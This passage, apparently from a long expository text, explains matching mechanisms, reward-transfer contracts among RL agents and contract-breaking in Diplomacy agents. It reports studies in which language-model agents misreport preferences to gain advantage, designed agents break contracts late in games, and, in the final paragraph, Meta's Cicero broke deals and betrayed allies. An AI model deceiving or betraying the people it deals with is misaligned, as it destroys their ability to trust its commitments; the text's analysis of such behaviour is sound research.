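3. Each rejected worker applies to the next firm on their list. The firm compares new applicants with the one on hold, keeps the best and rejects the rest.
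4. When no rejected worker has a firm left to try, every hold becomes a match.

Deferred acceptance produces a stable matching, which means that nobody would rather be alone than with their partner (the participation constraint), and no worker and firm would both prefer each other to the partners they got. Economists call such a worker and firm a blocking pair. No blocking pair remains because a worker who prefers another firm has already applied there, and that firm turned them down for somebody it liked more.

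A market can have more than one stable matching, as in this example:

| | First choice | Second choice |
|---|---|---|
| Worker A | X | Y |
| Worker B | Y | X |
| Firm X | B | A |
| Firm Y | A | B |

If the workers propose, A applies to X and B to Y. Each firm has only one applicant, so the procedure stops, and both workers get their first choice. If the firms propose, X makes an offer to B and Y to A, and both firms get their first choice. Each matching is stable because the side that proposed has nothing to gain by leaving.

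In general, the proposing side gets its best stable matching and the other side its worst, if nobody is indifferent between two partners. To see why proposers do best when workers make the offers, call a firm achievable for a worker if some stable matching pairs them. Suppose some firm rejects a worker for whom it is achievable, and that the first time this happens, firm F rejects worker V in favour of worker W. No achievable firm has rejected W yet, so W prefers F to every other achievable firm. In the stable matching that pairs V with F, W must therefore have a firm they like less than F, or none. But F prefers W to V, so W and F would form a blocking pair, which a stable matching cannot contain. Firms therefore never reject workers for whom they are achievable, and each worker ends up with their best achievable firm.

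Suppose worker V is matched with firm F when workers propose. V does worse in any stable matching that pairs V with another firm. If F also did worse in that matching, V and F would form a blocking pair, and the matching would not be stable. So F does at least as well in every other stable matching as it does when workers propose.

In Rubinstein's game, the opener has an advantage because the other party loses by waiting. In these matching markets nobody loses by waiting, so faster software doesn't reduce the proposing side's advantage. The right to propose can get someone a better partner, but it can't help anyone who would otherwise be unmatched, because the same people stay unmatched in every stable matching.

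### Who can safely tell the truth

A worker who proposes can't gain by misreporting their preferences. Trying for a popular firm first does no harm, because a rejection doesn't reduce their chances anywhere else.

The accepting side has no such guarantee. Suppose the workers in the example propose, but firm X claims that it would hire only B. X rejects A, who then applies to Y. Y prefers A and drops B, who applies to X, so X gets its first choice. Roth and Peranson (1999), in *The Redesign of the Matching Market for American Physicians*, explain that when firms propose, any applicant who can gain by lying can do so by leaving the lowest choices off their list, as X did. Knowing where to stop the list takes information that few people have, and an applicant who cuts too many names ends up unmatched.

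Reporting true preferences is also guaranteed to be a proposer's best strategy only if each proposer wants one partner. A hospital with several vacancies can sometimes gain by misreporting its preferences, even when hospitals propose.

### The American residency match

New doctors in the United States get their first hospital jobs through the National Resident Matching Program. Before a clearinghouse began matching them in the early 1950s, hospitals competed by hiring earlier and earlier, and by the 1940s they typically signed students two years before the job began. Applicants now interview at hospitals, both sides submit ranked lists, and a computer matches them.

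The National Resident Matching Program (NRMP) long used an algorithm in which hospitals made most of the proposals. In 1995 medical students and a consumer group argued that it favoured employers, and the program's board asked Alvin Roth and Elliott Peranson to design one in which applicants propose. In *The Effects of the Change in the NRMP Matching Algorithm*, Roth and Peranson (1997) ran both algorithms on the lists from five past years. With applicants proposing, 91 of about 111,000 applicants would have received a different match, 65 of them a better one and 26 a worse one.

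In the simple model, no applicant could do worse if applicants made the offers instead of hospitals. The residency match is more complicated, partly because about 4% of applicants look for jobs as couples. Suppose a hospital rejects one doctor to hold another, who then withdraws because their spouse has lost a post nearby. The hospital now wishes it had kept the first doctor, which never happens in the simple procedure. With couples, a stable matching may not even exist, although the program had found one every year since at least the mid-1970s. In the separate thoracic surgery match, which has no such links, the change would have helped four applicants over five years and, as the theory predicts, hurt none.

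Roth and Peranson give two reasons why the choice of proposing side mattered so little. First, applicants largely agree on which hospitals are best, and hospitals largely agree on which applicants are best. If they agreed completely, only one matching would be stable. Second, no applicant can interview at every hospital. In simulated markets with more than 10,000 applicants and as many jobs, where each applicant ranked only 15 jobs, fewer than 0.1% of applicants got a different match when the other side proposed, even though preferences were random. If applicants could rank every job, the share affected would grow with the size of the market.

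The difference between the algorithms was just as small in the simulations, where applicants reported their preferences honestly. This answers the objection that real applicants might have hidden a larger difference by strategically shortening their lists.

Even if the change affects only a tiny share of applicants, it can matter a lot to them. Supporters argued that a hospital may see little difference between its 7th and 17th choices, while a doctor knows very well whether they want to live in Seattle or Miami. The board voted unanimously to let applicants propose, and the new algorithm first ran in March 1998.

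Software agents could weaken the second reason. If an agent can easily assess thousands of partners, long lists become practical, and the choice of proposing side could matter more than it does for doctors. But copies of one model might rank partners similarly, which would make that choice matter less.

### Language models in a matching market

*Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) compares free negotiation with five matching mechanisms. Each market had five agents on the proposing side and five on the accepting side, and every agent knew everyone's preferences. The agents ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash or on GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning switched off. The researchers presented the market as one for jobs, high schools or nursery places, used five sets of preferences, and repeated each combination 100 times.

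In free negotiation, agents exchanged messages for up to 30 rounds, and an acceptance was immediately final. In one version, a program paired the agents at random each round, and in the other, the proposers chose whom to approach. In the mechanisms, each proposer submitted one ranking, and a program carried out the remaining steps.

Deferred acceptance produced a stable matching in at least 86% of trials in every condition, and random pairing in at most 60%. When proposers chose whom to approach, the rate was below 70% in most conditions but reached 99 or 100% in a few. The pattern was similar for efficient matchings, in which no rearrangement could help one proposer without hurting another. The best mechanism produced one in at least 99% of trials, and random pairing in at most 46%.

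These results don't show that agents need a central program, because free negotiation also lacked provisional acceptance. A company that hired early could not switch to a better applicant, and Hoshino and colleagues did not test a version in which it could. *From Preference to Reciprocity* (2026) reports better results for decentralised matching in a simulated Chinese marriage market. Its language-model agents met only some of the possible partners and learned from experience who was likely to accept them. They compared favourably with classical and decentralised methods on welfare and stability, but that market differs in many ways from the one with five agents on each side, so we can't tell which difference mattered.

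### Stability can be expensive for proposers

The best stable matching for the proposers may still be poor for them. With one of the five sets of preferences, honest job seekers get their fifth, third, fourth, third and fourth choices under deferred acceptance. Much of this happens because some applicants hold a place temporarily, displace others and then lose it themselves.

Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance (EADA) finds such applicants, deletes the company in question from their lists and runs the procedure again. Here, the first job seeker still gets their fifth choice, but the others get their first, first, first and third choices. However, the first job seeker and one of the companies form a blocking pair, because they would rather have each other than their assigned matches. EADA also loses the guarantee that honesty is always best.

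The Boston mechanism, once used for that city's schools, makes each acceptance final immediately. Suppose schools X and Y have one seat each. Ann and Ben rank X first and Y second, while Cal ranks Y first. X prefers Ann to Ben, and Y prefers Ben to Cal. If Ben ranks the schools honestly, X rejects him after Cal has already taken the seat at Y. Ben would get Y if he listed it first. Under deferred acceptance, he can list X first and still get Y, because Y drops Cal when Ben applies.

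Honesty is the best choice under the other two mechanisms. In random serial dictatorship, a lottery sets the order in which proposers pick from what is left. In top trading cycles, each proposer points to their favourite partner, and each accepting party points to the proposer it ranks highest. When the pointing forms a loop, every proposer in it gets the partner they chose. This lets two students, for example, in effect swap their priority at two schools.

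### Honesty when it pays and when it doesn't

Hoshino and colleagues counted how often proposers submitted their true ranking. The human figures come from several laboratory experiments.

| Mechanism | Is honesty always best for proposers? | Honest rankings, models | Honest rankings, people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred acceptance | Yes | 95% | About 55% |
| EADA | No | 87% | About 70% |
| Random serial dictatorship | Yes | 99–100% | 40–60% |
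| Top trading cycles | Yes | Mostly 70–90% with Gemini, higher than EADA with GPT | 56–96% |
| Boston | No | Lowest of the five | Often dishonest |

The first two rows allow the closest comparison, because the models received instructions from the human experiment and two of the same kinds of market. People were more honest under EADA, which lacks the formal guarantee, than under deferred acceptance, which has it. The models reversed that order, as theory would suggest, but were more honest than people under both. (The paper's printed example of the prompt for deferred acceptance includes the extra step that belongs to EADA. This may be a printing error, since the models responded differently to the two mechanisms, but it makes the comparison less certain.)

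Top trading cycles do not fit the pattern. Gemini submitted honest rankings less often under this mechanism than under EADA, even though a false ranking could not improve its match. GPT submitted them more often. False rankings under top trading cycles reduced efficiency, to below 50% in some versions of the job market, although honest rankings would have produced an efficient result every time.

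One possible explanation is complexity, since picking in turn is easy to understand and both models were almost perfectly honest under that rule. Another is memory, since some agents named the mechanism or its best strategy although the prompt mentioned neither. An agent that recalls the right answer from a textbook might do worse under a new mechanism with the same guarantee. The study can't separate these two explanations. Wording also mattered. Averaged over all the mechanisms, proposers were honest less often when the market was about jobs than when it was about schools, although the rules were identical.

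The models often lied effectively when lying could benefit them. Under the Boston mechanism, most agents that misreported got the same partner as under universal honesty or a better one. Under EADA, misreporting seldom helped and often hurt. People rarely find a lie that helps them, but a designer can't assume the same of these agents.

### What would change if the other side proposed

Only proposers submitted rankings in the experiment, and a program applied the accepting side's true preferences. The study therefore doesn't show whether a model acting for a company would cut its list short, as firm X did. Hoshino and colleagues also didn't swap the two sides, but they publish all the preferences, so we can calculate the matches deferred acceptance would produce with either side proposing if everyone were honest. In the table, 1 means everyone on that side gets their first choice.

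| Set of preferences | Job seekers who get a different company | Job seekers' average choice, if they propose | Job seekers' average choice, if companies propose | Companies' average choice, if job seekers propose | Companies' average choice, if they propose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 2 of 5 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 0 of 5 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
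| 4 | 5 of 5 | 2.0 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 2 of 5 | 2.6 | 3.2 | 2.2 | 1.4 |

Swapping which side proposes would change the match of nine out of 25 job seekers, compared with fewer than one in 1,000 in the residency data. In the fourth set, everyone would get a different partner. In the first and third sets, it makes no difference which side proposes, because only one matching is stable. These markets are tiny, every agent ranks every possible partner, and the researchers chose several of the sets to make lying profitable, so nine in 25 is not an estimate for a real market.

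## Contracts that learning agents propose to one another

In the matching markets, a company that lost its favourite worker to a rival got nothing in return, because the parties could not pay one another. Payments let those who gain from a plan compensate those who lose, and they can also change what each party wants to do. *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) adds such payments to games played by artificial agents trained by reinforcement learning (RL). Before a game begins, one agent proposes a contract that moves reward between the agents according to what they do. The contract binds them all if every other agent accepts it; otherwise, they play the game without it.

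### A fine and a signing fee

The method addresses social dilemmas, in which each party's best choice leaves everyone worse off. The best-known example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties each choose to cooperate or defect. These tables list Party 1's payoff first.

| No contract | Party 2 cooperates | Party 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Party 1 cooperates | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| Party 1 defects | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

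Each party gets 1 more by defecting, whatever the other does. Both therefore defect and get −2 each, although each would get −1 if both cooperated. Suppose Party 1 proposes that any party that defects must pay the other 1.5.

| Fine of 1.5 | Party 2 cooperates | Party 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Party 1 cooperates | −1, −1 | −1.5, −1.5 |
| Party 1 defects | −1.5, −1.5 | −2, −2 |

If both defect, the two fines cancel out. Each party now loses 0.5 by defecting, whatever the other does, so both cooperate. Any fine above 1 would have the same effect.

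This contract raises the total from −4 to −2, and the parties split the surplus of 2 equally. But Party 1 can keep more by adding a signing fee of 1, which Party 2 pays on accepting. The fee does not depend on what either party does later, so both still cooperate. Party 1 ends up with 0 and Party 2 with −2, the same as its fallback. Both parties consent and the total is as high as it can be, but the proposer takes the whole gain, as in the ultimatum game.

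### Why a selfish proposer maximizes the total

Christoffersen and colleagues prove a general version of this result. It covers games with any number of agents and steps, as long as the agents fully observe the situation and the space of possible contracts is rich enough. In every subgame-perfect equilibrium, the agents then behave in the way that gives the highest total reward. The argument runs as follows:

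1. Find the joint plan with the highest total reward, and call that total W.
2. Write a contract that fines any agent for departing from the plan, by more than it could gain from doing so, and gives the money to the others. Each agent then does best by following the plan.
3. Add signing payments that leave each of the other agents with exactly its fallback.
4. The others accept. If one of them refused because it was indifferent, the proposer could win its consent by offering a tiny amount more. But there would always be an even smaller amount that also worked, so the proposer would have no best offer, and an equilibrium requires one.
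5. The proposer now gets W minus the others' fallbacks. It cannot get more, because the total cannot exceed W and the others veto anything below their fallbacks. Any contract that led to a lower total would leave the proposer with less.

The proposer gives the others fixed amounts and keeps the rest, so it gains most from the plan with the largest total. In Fuad Ali's committee of language models, one party vetoed that plan. If the proposer could have included transfers in its offer, it could have given that party the nine points it stood to lose and taken 29 from the third party. Both would then have had their fallback of 42, and the proposer would have had 97 points instead of the 41 it got.

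The theorem is consistent with Myerson and Satterthwaite's impossibility result because it assumes that nobody has private information. Suppose instead that Party 1 gains 1 from mutual cooperation but knows only that Party 2 gains somewhere between 0 and 2, with every value equally likely. If Party 1 charges a signing fee f, Party 2 accepts with probability 1 − f/2, and Party 1's expected gain is (1 + f)(1 − f/2). This is largest at f = 0.5, where Party 2 refuses one time in four, even though cooperation would always have benefited both.

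With three or more agents, the order of the votes matters too. If they vote at the same time and two agents each expect the other to refuse, neither loses anything by refusing, so a contract that benefits everyone can fail. Voting one after another avoids this, because the last voter knows its vote decides. The result also depends on having only one proposer, and Christoffersen and colleagues give an example in which it fails once a second agent can propose a contract. The contract also has to be binding, unlike the agreements in the next section.

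### Limiting what the proposer can take

The theorem concerns only total welfare, so a contract can be efficient but very unfair. Christoffersen and colleagues suggest limiting the transfers in a contract, but acknowledge that this could reduce welfare. The prisoner's dilemma shows both effects. Suppose a cap limits each party's total payments, including the fee and any fine. Party 2 gets 0 minus the cap at worst if it defects alone, and −1 minus the fee if it cooperates. The fee therefore cannot exceed the cap minus 1, or Party 2 would rather defect.

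With a cap of 2, Party 1 can charge the full fee of 1. With a cap of 1.5, it can charge only 0.5, which leaves Party 1 with −0.5 and Party 2 with −1.5. As the cap approaches 1, the fee disappears and the two share the gain equally. With a cap below 1, no contract can make mutual cooperation an equilibrium. A designer who doesn't know the payoffs could easily set the cap too high to protect anyone or too low to allow cooperation.

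Another option is to change the proposer's objective. *Fair Contracts in Principal-Agent Games with Heterogeneous Types* (2025) argues that those who write contracts should consider the health of the whole system. In this example, though, giving some weight to the other party's reward isn't enough to produce an equal split. If Party 1 values Party 2's reward half as much as its own, each unit of the fee still raises its score by half a unit, so it charges the full fee. At any weight above 1, it would give reward away instead. An equal split requires an objective that penalizes inequality or a rule for dividing the gain.

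*Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* mentions one such rule, the Coco value, as a reference point for negotiations between two players. The rule gives each player half of the highest possible total payoff, then adjusts the shares for how well each would do in a contest over the difference between their payoffs. Neither party has an advantage in this prisoner's dilemma, so each gets −1 and there is no signing fee.

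The protocol could also give the other party a chance to propose. If a refusal led to another round with a randomly chosen proposer, as in Baron and Ferejohn's committee, the fee would fall to 0.1 at a discount factor of 0.9.

### What the agents learned

Christoffersen and colleagues also trained agents to use contracts. Their single-move games included the prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game, and their longer games simulated traffic, pollution and the use of a shared resource. In the pollution game, apples grow only if somebody cleans a river, but cleaning earns no reward, so each selfish agent leaves it to the others. A contract can require the others to transfer reward to whoever cleans.

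For comparison, the researchers trained agents separately without contracts, and a single controller that ran all the agents to maximise total reward. Another group of agents could give reward away but not attach conditions to it. With contracts, standard learning algorithms reached socially optimal behaviour, according to the paper.

These experiments come from an earlier period of AI research. The agents were neural networks trained from scratch for one game, and they did not write contracts in words. The researchers decided which actions a contract could reward or punish, and the agents chose the size of the payment. This left out much of what makes real contracts hard to write, including the first step of noticing that the dirty river is the problem.

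A later version of the work, *Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Haupt, Christoffersen and colleagues, 2024), shows that a richer set of possible contracts leads to higher welfare even when agents observe only part of the situation. Because a larger set also gives a learning agent more to search through, this version adds a training method, MOCA, to help agents explore the contracts.

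MOCA did much worse in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025), where agents trained with it soon settled on mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma described above. The researchers' explanation is that nobody had chosen a suitable set of contracts by hand. They used the released code, but they were testing a rival to their own method and may have put less effort into tuning it. Whatever the cause, the theorem covers only what rational agents would sign, and an agent that learns by trial and error may never come across a contract that the others accept.

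### Promises that nobody has to accept

A veto does more than protect the party that holds it. The economists Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie (2005) studied games in which all parties can make binding promises of payment before they act, without anyone's consent. They found that such promises can lead to inefficient outcomes even in games that have an efficient equilibrium without them. Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments*, explain why with a version of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight.

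| | Party 2 swerves | Party 2 goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Party 1 swerves | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |
| Party 1 goes straight | 2, 0 | −10, −10 |

The total payoff is highest, at 3, if Party 1 swerves and Party 2 goes straight. But Party 1 can promise Party 2 a payment of 20 in exactly that case. Swerving would then leave Party 1 with −19, which is worse than a crash, so Party 1 will go straight whatever Party 2 does, and Party 2 has to swerve. Party 1 gets 2 instead of 1, Party 2 gets 0 instead of 2, and Party 1 never pays the 20. The promise works as a threat, and Party 2 would veto it if it could.

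Promises can harm the recipient in another way. In a second game, both parties get 0 if they both choose A and −2 if they choose differently. If both choose B, Party 1 gets 10 and Party 2 gets −3. Party 2 will not choose B unless it is paid, but a promise of slightly more than 1 is enough. If Party 1 then chooses B, Party 2 gets −2 by choosing A and slightly more than −2 by choosing B. Party 2 therefore chooses B and ends up with less than the 0 it would get without any promise.

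Geffner and colleagues consider two remedies. The first lets any party void all the promises in a vote held after they are made. This works in theory, but they think it is usually unrealistic to let parties cancel one another's binding contracts.

The second is to let the parties promise only a little at a time. In each round, everyone can add promises up to a fixed cap, and the next round takes place only if all agree. Otherwise they play the game with the promises made so far. In the second game, with a cap of 1, Party 1 can use each of six rounds to promise Party 2 one more unit for choosing B. Both then choose B, and Party 1 gets 4 while Party 2 gets 3. If Party 1 stops early, Party 2 ends the rounds and both choose A, so Party 1 loses the 4 it would have earned. Party 1 cannot escape this punishment with one more promise, because a promise of at most 1 is too small.

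Geffner and colleagues prove that, apart from some exceptional cases, this protocol can support any division of the highest total that leaves everyone better off than an equilibrium of the original game. Their guarantee is weaker than that of Christoffersen and colleagues in that some equilibria may still be inefficient. In return, no single party automatically takes the whole gain. The parties still have to agree on a division, and Geffner and colleagues suggest a default such as equal shares.

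### Plans that bind only if everyone commits

Contracts of this kind require a way to move reward from one agent to another, which Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues think may not be feasible in practice. Their agents commit to actions instead. At each step of the game, the protocol has three stages:

1. Each agent announces the action it proposes to take.
2. Each agent sees all the proposals and decides whether to commit to them.
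3. If everyone commits, they carry out the proposed actions. If anyone declines, all of them act freely.

Each agent proposes its own part of the plan and has a veto over the whole. In the prisoner's dilemma, if both agents propose to cooperate and both commit, each gets −1. If either declines, neither is bound, and both defect and get −2. An agent gains nothing by proposing to defect, because the other declines. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium, and neither agent can charge the other a fee.

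Mutual defection is an equilibrium too, so the agents have to find the better one. In the training method, each agent estimates how a change in its proposal would affect the others' willingness to commit, and adjusts the proposal accordingly. An optional penalty discourages proposals that would leave any agent worse off than acting freely. (The researchers call this an incentive-compatibility constraint, but in the terms used here it is a participation constraint.)

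The agents learned to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. They committed to plans in which both cooperated, or in which only the other agent did, and declined plans in which they alone cooperated. Without a joint commitment, they defected. They also learned to cooperate in a game in which two agents moved along a row of squares and each could gain 1 by taking a step that made the other lose 2. Agents trained with the other methods in the comparison did not learn to cooperate in this second game.

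A veto at every step can block a good long-term deal. In another of their games, one agent can give up 1 so that the other gains 2. No single step benefits both, so the agent that would lose 1 would decline. If they take turns, each has a net gain of 1 every two steps. The agents learned to take turns once the researchers let them commit to several steps at a time, so that each voted on the whole exchange.

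The protocol also worked in a public goods game with up to ten agents. Contributions go into a pool, which grows by half before the agents share it equally. With ten agents, a contribution of 1 returns only 0.15 to the agent that makes it, so a selfish agent contributes nothing. If all ten contribute 1, each gains 0.5. With the participation penalty, the agents agreed on more than 99% of joint proposals, and most learned to propose contributing.

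Agents can still free-ride here under unanimity. If nine agents contribute and the tenth proposes to give nothing, each contributor gains 0.35 and the free-rider gains 1.35. No contributor has a good reason to decline unless it expects a better plan later. Up to three of the ten could free-ride and the others would still be better off than without the plan. The right to draft one's own part of the agreement can therefore be worth a lot, much like the proposer's right to set a signing fee.

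Contracts that commit agents to actions can also be a burden to write, as *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* points out, because an agent must know which joint actions it would accept in every possible situation. A payment for each piece of rubbish removed from a river is much simpler to specify than a timetable of who cleans when.

### Mediators for those who opt in

A mediator can replace the joint plan with a standing offer to act for anyone who wants it. In the prisoner's dilemma, the mediator could cooperate for both parties if both opt in, and defect on behalf of the one that opts in if the other doesn't. A party whose opponent opts in gets −1 by opting in too and at best −2 by staying out. If the opponent stays out, opting in gives the same result as defecting, which is the best choice in that case. Opting in is therefore always at least as good as staying out,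 and neither party has to propose anything.

With more than two parties, such a mediator can still act for the willing agents when others stay out. For example, it can keep eight of ten agents cooperating if cooperation among the eight is still worth it to them. Under the protocol of Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues, by contrast, a single refusal releases everyone. However, whoever chooses the mediator's rule has much of the power that a proposer has elsewhere.

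Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues compared their method with mediators that learned their rule by maximizing the agents' total reward. In the prisoner's dilemma, an unconstrained mediator performed second best, after their method. A version with constraints meant to respect each agent's self-interest did not settle on either cooperation or defection. The researchers suspect that it misjudged the agents' expected rewards during training, so the result is weak evidence of how well the simple rule would work.

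In *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, a 2026 position paper from the Technion in Israel, Madmon and Tennenholtz propose mediation before two agents start bargaining. At that stage, the agents' principals choose which models and tools to use, and each principal's choice affects the other side. A platform could forbid some choices, recommend others or pay for them.

To illustrate this, they used existing data on 13 older language models that had bargained by alternating offers. If each principal picks the model that serves it best, given the other's choice, their payoffs total about 0.073. Restricting both principals to a selection of Google's Gemini models raises the total by about 11%. Recommending pairs of models, with vouchers for principals who follow the advice, raises it by about 30%, but the vouchers cost the platform roughly a third of the gain. These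 figures are calculated from average scores, and no platform has tried the scheme on real principals. The restriction works only if the platform leaves out one of the Gemini models, because including it creates another equilibrium that is worse than having no mediator.

A mediator that can impose a rule without the parties' consent may leave one of them worse off. In Madmon and Tennenholtz's invented example, one principal gives its agent a tool for looking up market prices. Banning the tool raises the two principals' combined payoff from 7.80 to 8.47, but the payoff of the principal that used it falls from 3.90 to 3.85, so that principal would veto the ban if it could. The other principal gains 0.72, so it could get both to agree with a side payment of 0.1.

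## Diplomacy players whose agreements can be broken

Nothing enforces an agreement in the board game Diplomacy, whereas agents that sign a contract enforced through their rewards cannot escape it. Seven players each control a country on an old map of Europe, and the first to hold 18 of the 34 supply centres wins. Each turn, the players negotiate, often in private, and then reveal their moves at the same time.

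Diplomacy players have to negotiate because units of equal strength block each other. *AI for the board game Diplomacy* (Bachrach and Kramár, 2022) gives the example of a red unit in Burgundy and a blue unit in Gascony that both try to enter Paris. Neither succeeds unless another unit, such as one in Picardy, supports it. Players can support one another's units, so two players who coordinate can take territory that neither could take alone. But a player who has promised support can still order the unit to do something else.

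*Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods* (Kramár, Eccles and colleagues, 2022) compares two negotiation protocols for Diplomacy agents at the AI company DeepMind. The agents used neural networks that had learned to play without communicating, first by imitating human players and then by reinforcement learning. The researchers added the ability to make contracts without training the networks further. Each contract covers two players and limits what they may do in the next turn. In the first experiments, agents always kept their contracts.

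### Two ways to reach a deal

Under the Mutual Proposal protocol, the researchers fix the terms and the agents decide only whom to make a deal with:

1. Each agent decides, for each of the others, whether to propose peace.
2. If two agents propose peace to each other, it holds between them for the next turn. If only one of them does, neither is bound.

Peace means neither agent may move into a province the other occupies, enter or hold a supply centre the other owns, or help another unit do so. An agent can be at peace with several others at once.

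Under the Propose-Choose protocol, the agents write the terms themselves:

1. Each agent may offer one contract to each of the others. The contract specifies what every unit of both agents will do in the next turn.
2. Each agent looks at all the contracts it has offered or received and chooses one.
3. Two agents have a deal only if they choose the same contract.

An agent can also indicate that it would accept either the contract it offered a partner or the one that partner offered it. If both agents would accept either contract but prefer different ones, a program picks one at random.

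Every agent has a veto under both protocols, but only Propose-Choose lets it decide what to offer. Propose-Choose also makes the agents compete for partners, because each can make only one deal per turn. An agent that offers a one-sided contract will probably lose its partner to another agent that offers better terms.

### How the agents judge a contract

The seven players' moves can combine in at least 10²¹ ways per turn, so an agent cannot examine them all. It samples moves that the players are likely to make, and a neural network estimates each player's chance of winning from the resulting positions. The agent then repeats this with the two partners limited to moves that the contract allows. Under Mutual Proposal, it proposes peace if the contract raises its own estimated chance of winning.

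Under Propose-Choose, the agent also has to find terms that its partner will accept. For this it uses the Nash bargaining solution, named after the mathematician John Nash. If the two parties' fallbacks are f₁ and f₂, the solution is the agreement (d₁, d₂) that gives both at least their fallback and maximizes the product of their gains:

(d₁ − f₁)(d₂ − f₂)

In this example, Red and Green can sign one of three contracts, and the payoffs are their chances of winning.

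| Contract | Red | Green | Red's gain | Green's gain | Product of gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (fallback) | 10% | 20% | – | – | – |
| X | 22% | 22% | 12 | 2 | 24 |
| Y | 16% | 27% | 6 | 7 | 42 |
| Z | 11% | 34% | 1 | 14 | 14 |

The solution is Y. Z has a larger total gain, but Red would get hardly any of it.

Nash proved that no other rule meets all four of these conditions: the parties never choose an agreement if another would be better for both; measuring a party's payoff in different units does not change which agreement they choose; parties in identical positions gain equally; and removing an agreement they would not have chosen does not affect their choice. When two parties divide a fixed sum, have fallbacks of zero and care only about their own shares, the solution is an equal split. Rubinstein's alternating offers lead to the same split if the parties are equally patient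 and the rounds are very short.

In Diplomacy, an agent's fallback is uncertain because an agent that fails to reach a deal with one player can still make one with another. The agents therefore simulate everyone's bargaining. They estimate the best deal for every pair of players, adjust each player's fallback to reflect the deal it could make with its best alternative partner, and repeat both steps.

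Suppose this raises Green's fallback to 26%. X would now make Green worse off. The product is 6 × 1 = 6 for Y and 1 × 8 = 8 for Z, so the solution becomes Z and Green gets 34%. The outside option helps Green here because the agents treat it as the fallback, whereas in Rubinstein's game it would not help, because Green was already getting 27%.

### What negotiation was worth

Kramár and colleagues ran games with one to six negotiating agents and filled the other places with silent agents that used the same networks. Negotiators won up to 2.49 times as often as silent agents under Propose-Choose and up to 1.56 times as often under Mutual Proposal. Their advantage grew with the number of negotiators, because each had more possible partners.

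The figure of 2.49 mostly reflects how badly a silent player does. If six negotiators face one silent agent and every game has a single winner, each negotiator wins about 15.6% of games and the silent agent wins 6.3%. Seven identical agents would each win 14.3%, so each negotiator gains little more than one percentage point, while the silent agent loses more than half its wins.

The contracts differed as well as the protocols, so the difference between 2.49 times and 56% doesn't show that Propose-Choose is the better protocol. A peace contract only rules out attacks, whereas a contract that specifies every move can arrange a joint attack. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that agents might do better under Mutual Proposal with another type of contract. The methods for judging contracts also differed, since an agent considering peace looked only at its own gain. Measuring the effect of the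 protocol would require offering the same contracts under both and having the agents judge them in the same way.

### When agents can break their agreements

Kramár and colleagues then let some agents break their contracts. A "simple deviator" negotiates like the others but chooses its moves as if it had agreed to nothing. A "conditional deviator" assumes that its partner will keep the contract, looks for its own best moves, and breaks the contract if it expects to gain.

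Agents that broke contracts won up to almost three times as often as agents that always kept them. Under Propose-Choose, an agent that breaks a contract has learned from it exactly what its partner plans to do, which is valuable because players otherwise have to guess one another's moves.

The researchers tried two defences. One type of agent refuses all further deals with a player that has broken a contract with it. This reduced the deviators' advantage, and in some mixes of agents it eliminated it. The other type, the sanctioning agent, also tries to make the deviator lose. For the rest of the game, it chooses the moves that maximize

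own chance of winning − deviator's chance of winning

Suppose one move gives the sanctioning agent a 20% chance of winning and the deviator 25%, and another gives them 17% and 15%. The sanctioning agent picks the second move, giving up 3 percentage points of its own chance to lower the deviator's by 10. When sanctioning agents outnumbered the deviators, they won much more often than the deviators did. They lost nothing when playing among themselves, because they change their behaviour only after someone breaks a contract.

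These deviators broke contracts for even a slight gain, so they provoked punishment early. Kramár and colleagues therefore designed a "learned deviator", which keeps its contracts until the immediate gain from a breach is large enough and the other players' ability to retaliate is low enough. They tuned both thresholds over many games against six sanctioning agents. The table shows the best version's results.

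| | Mutual Proposal | Propose-Choose |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts it kept | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Average turn in which it broke a contract | 82 | 93 |
| Average length of games with a breach | 101 turns | 110 turns |
| Games with a breach that it won | 53.1% | 52.6% |
| Its overall wins, compared with a sanctioning agent's | 1.7% more | 1.0% more |

An advantage of 1.7% means winning about 14.5% of games instead of 14.25%, so the threat of punishment removed nearly all the gain from breaking contracts. The deviator won 53% of games after a breach, but this is weak evidence of how much the breach itself helped, because the deviator waited for a favourable position before breaking the contract. Human players sometimes do the same, keeping their promises until one decisive betrayal late in the game.

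### Why punishment may not last

Punishing a player that breaks an agreement lowers the punisher's own chance of winning. A player that only wanted to win might therefore prefer not to punish after a breach, so its threat would not be credible. Sanctioning agents carry out the threat because the researchers built punishment into their objective.

If sanctioning agents could keep learning, they might abandon the objective of punishing agents that break contracts, because they could gain slightly by copying the learned deviator's late breaches. As more of them broke contracts, punishment would do more harm to the punishers' own results, and some would stop punishing. Breaking contracts would then become advantageous again. Kramár and colleagues therefore concluded that a population of sanctioning agents is only close to an equilibrium.

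One suggestion is that agents could play many games against the same opponents, so that a breach in the last turns of one game would have consequences in the next. A reputation system could also help. In the experiments, an agent punished only breaches of its own contracts, and a deviator started the next game with a clean record.

A principal could program its agent to punish every breach, but this threat, like a programmed series of offers, works only if others believe the principal can't switch it off.

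### Promises between language models

The DeepMind agents exchanged formal contracts, so a program could check whether they kept them. Language models make promises in ordinary sentences, so someone has to judge what they promised. Meta's Cicero, a 2022 system that combined a language model with a planning program, negotiated with people in the full game. Its developers said its training made it "largely honest and helpful". *AI Deception* (2023) examined transcripts of its games and reported that it broke deals and betrayed allies once they no longer helped it win.

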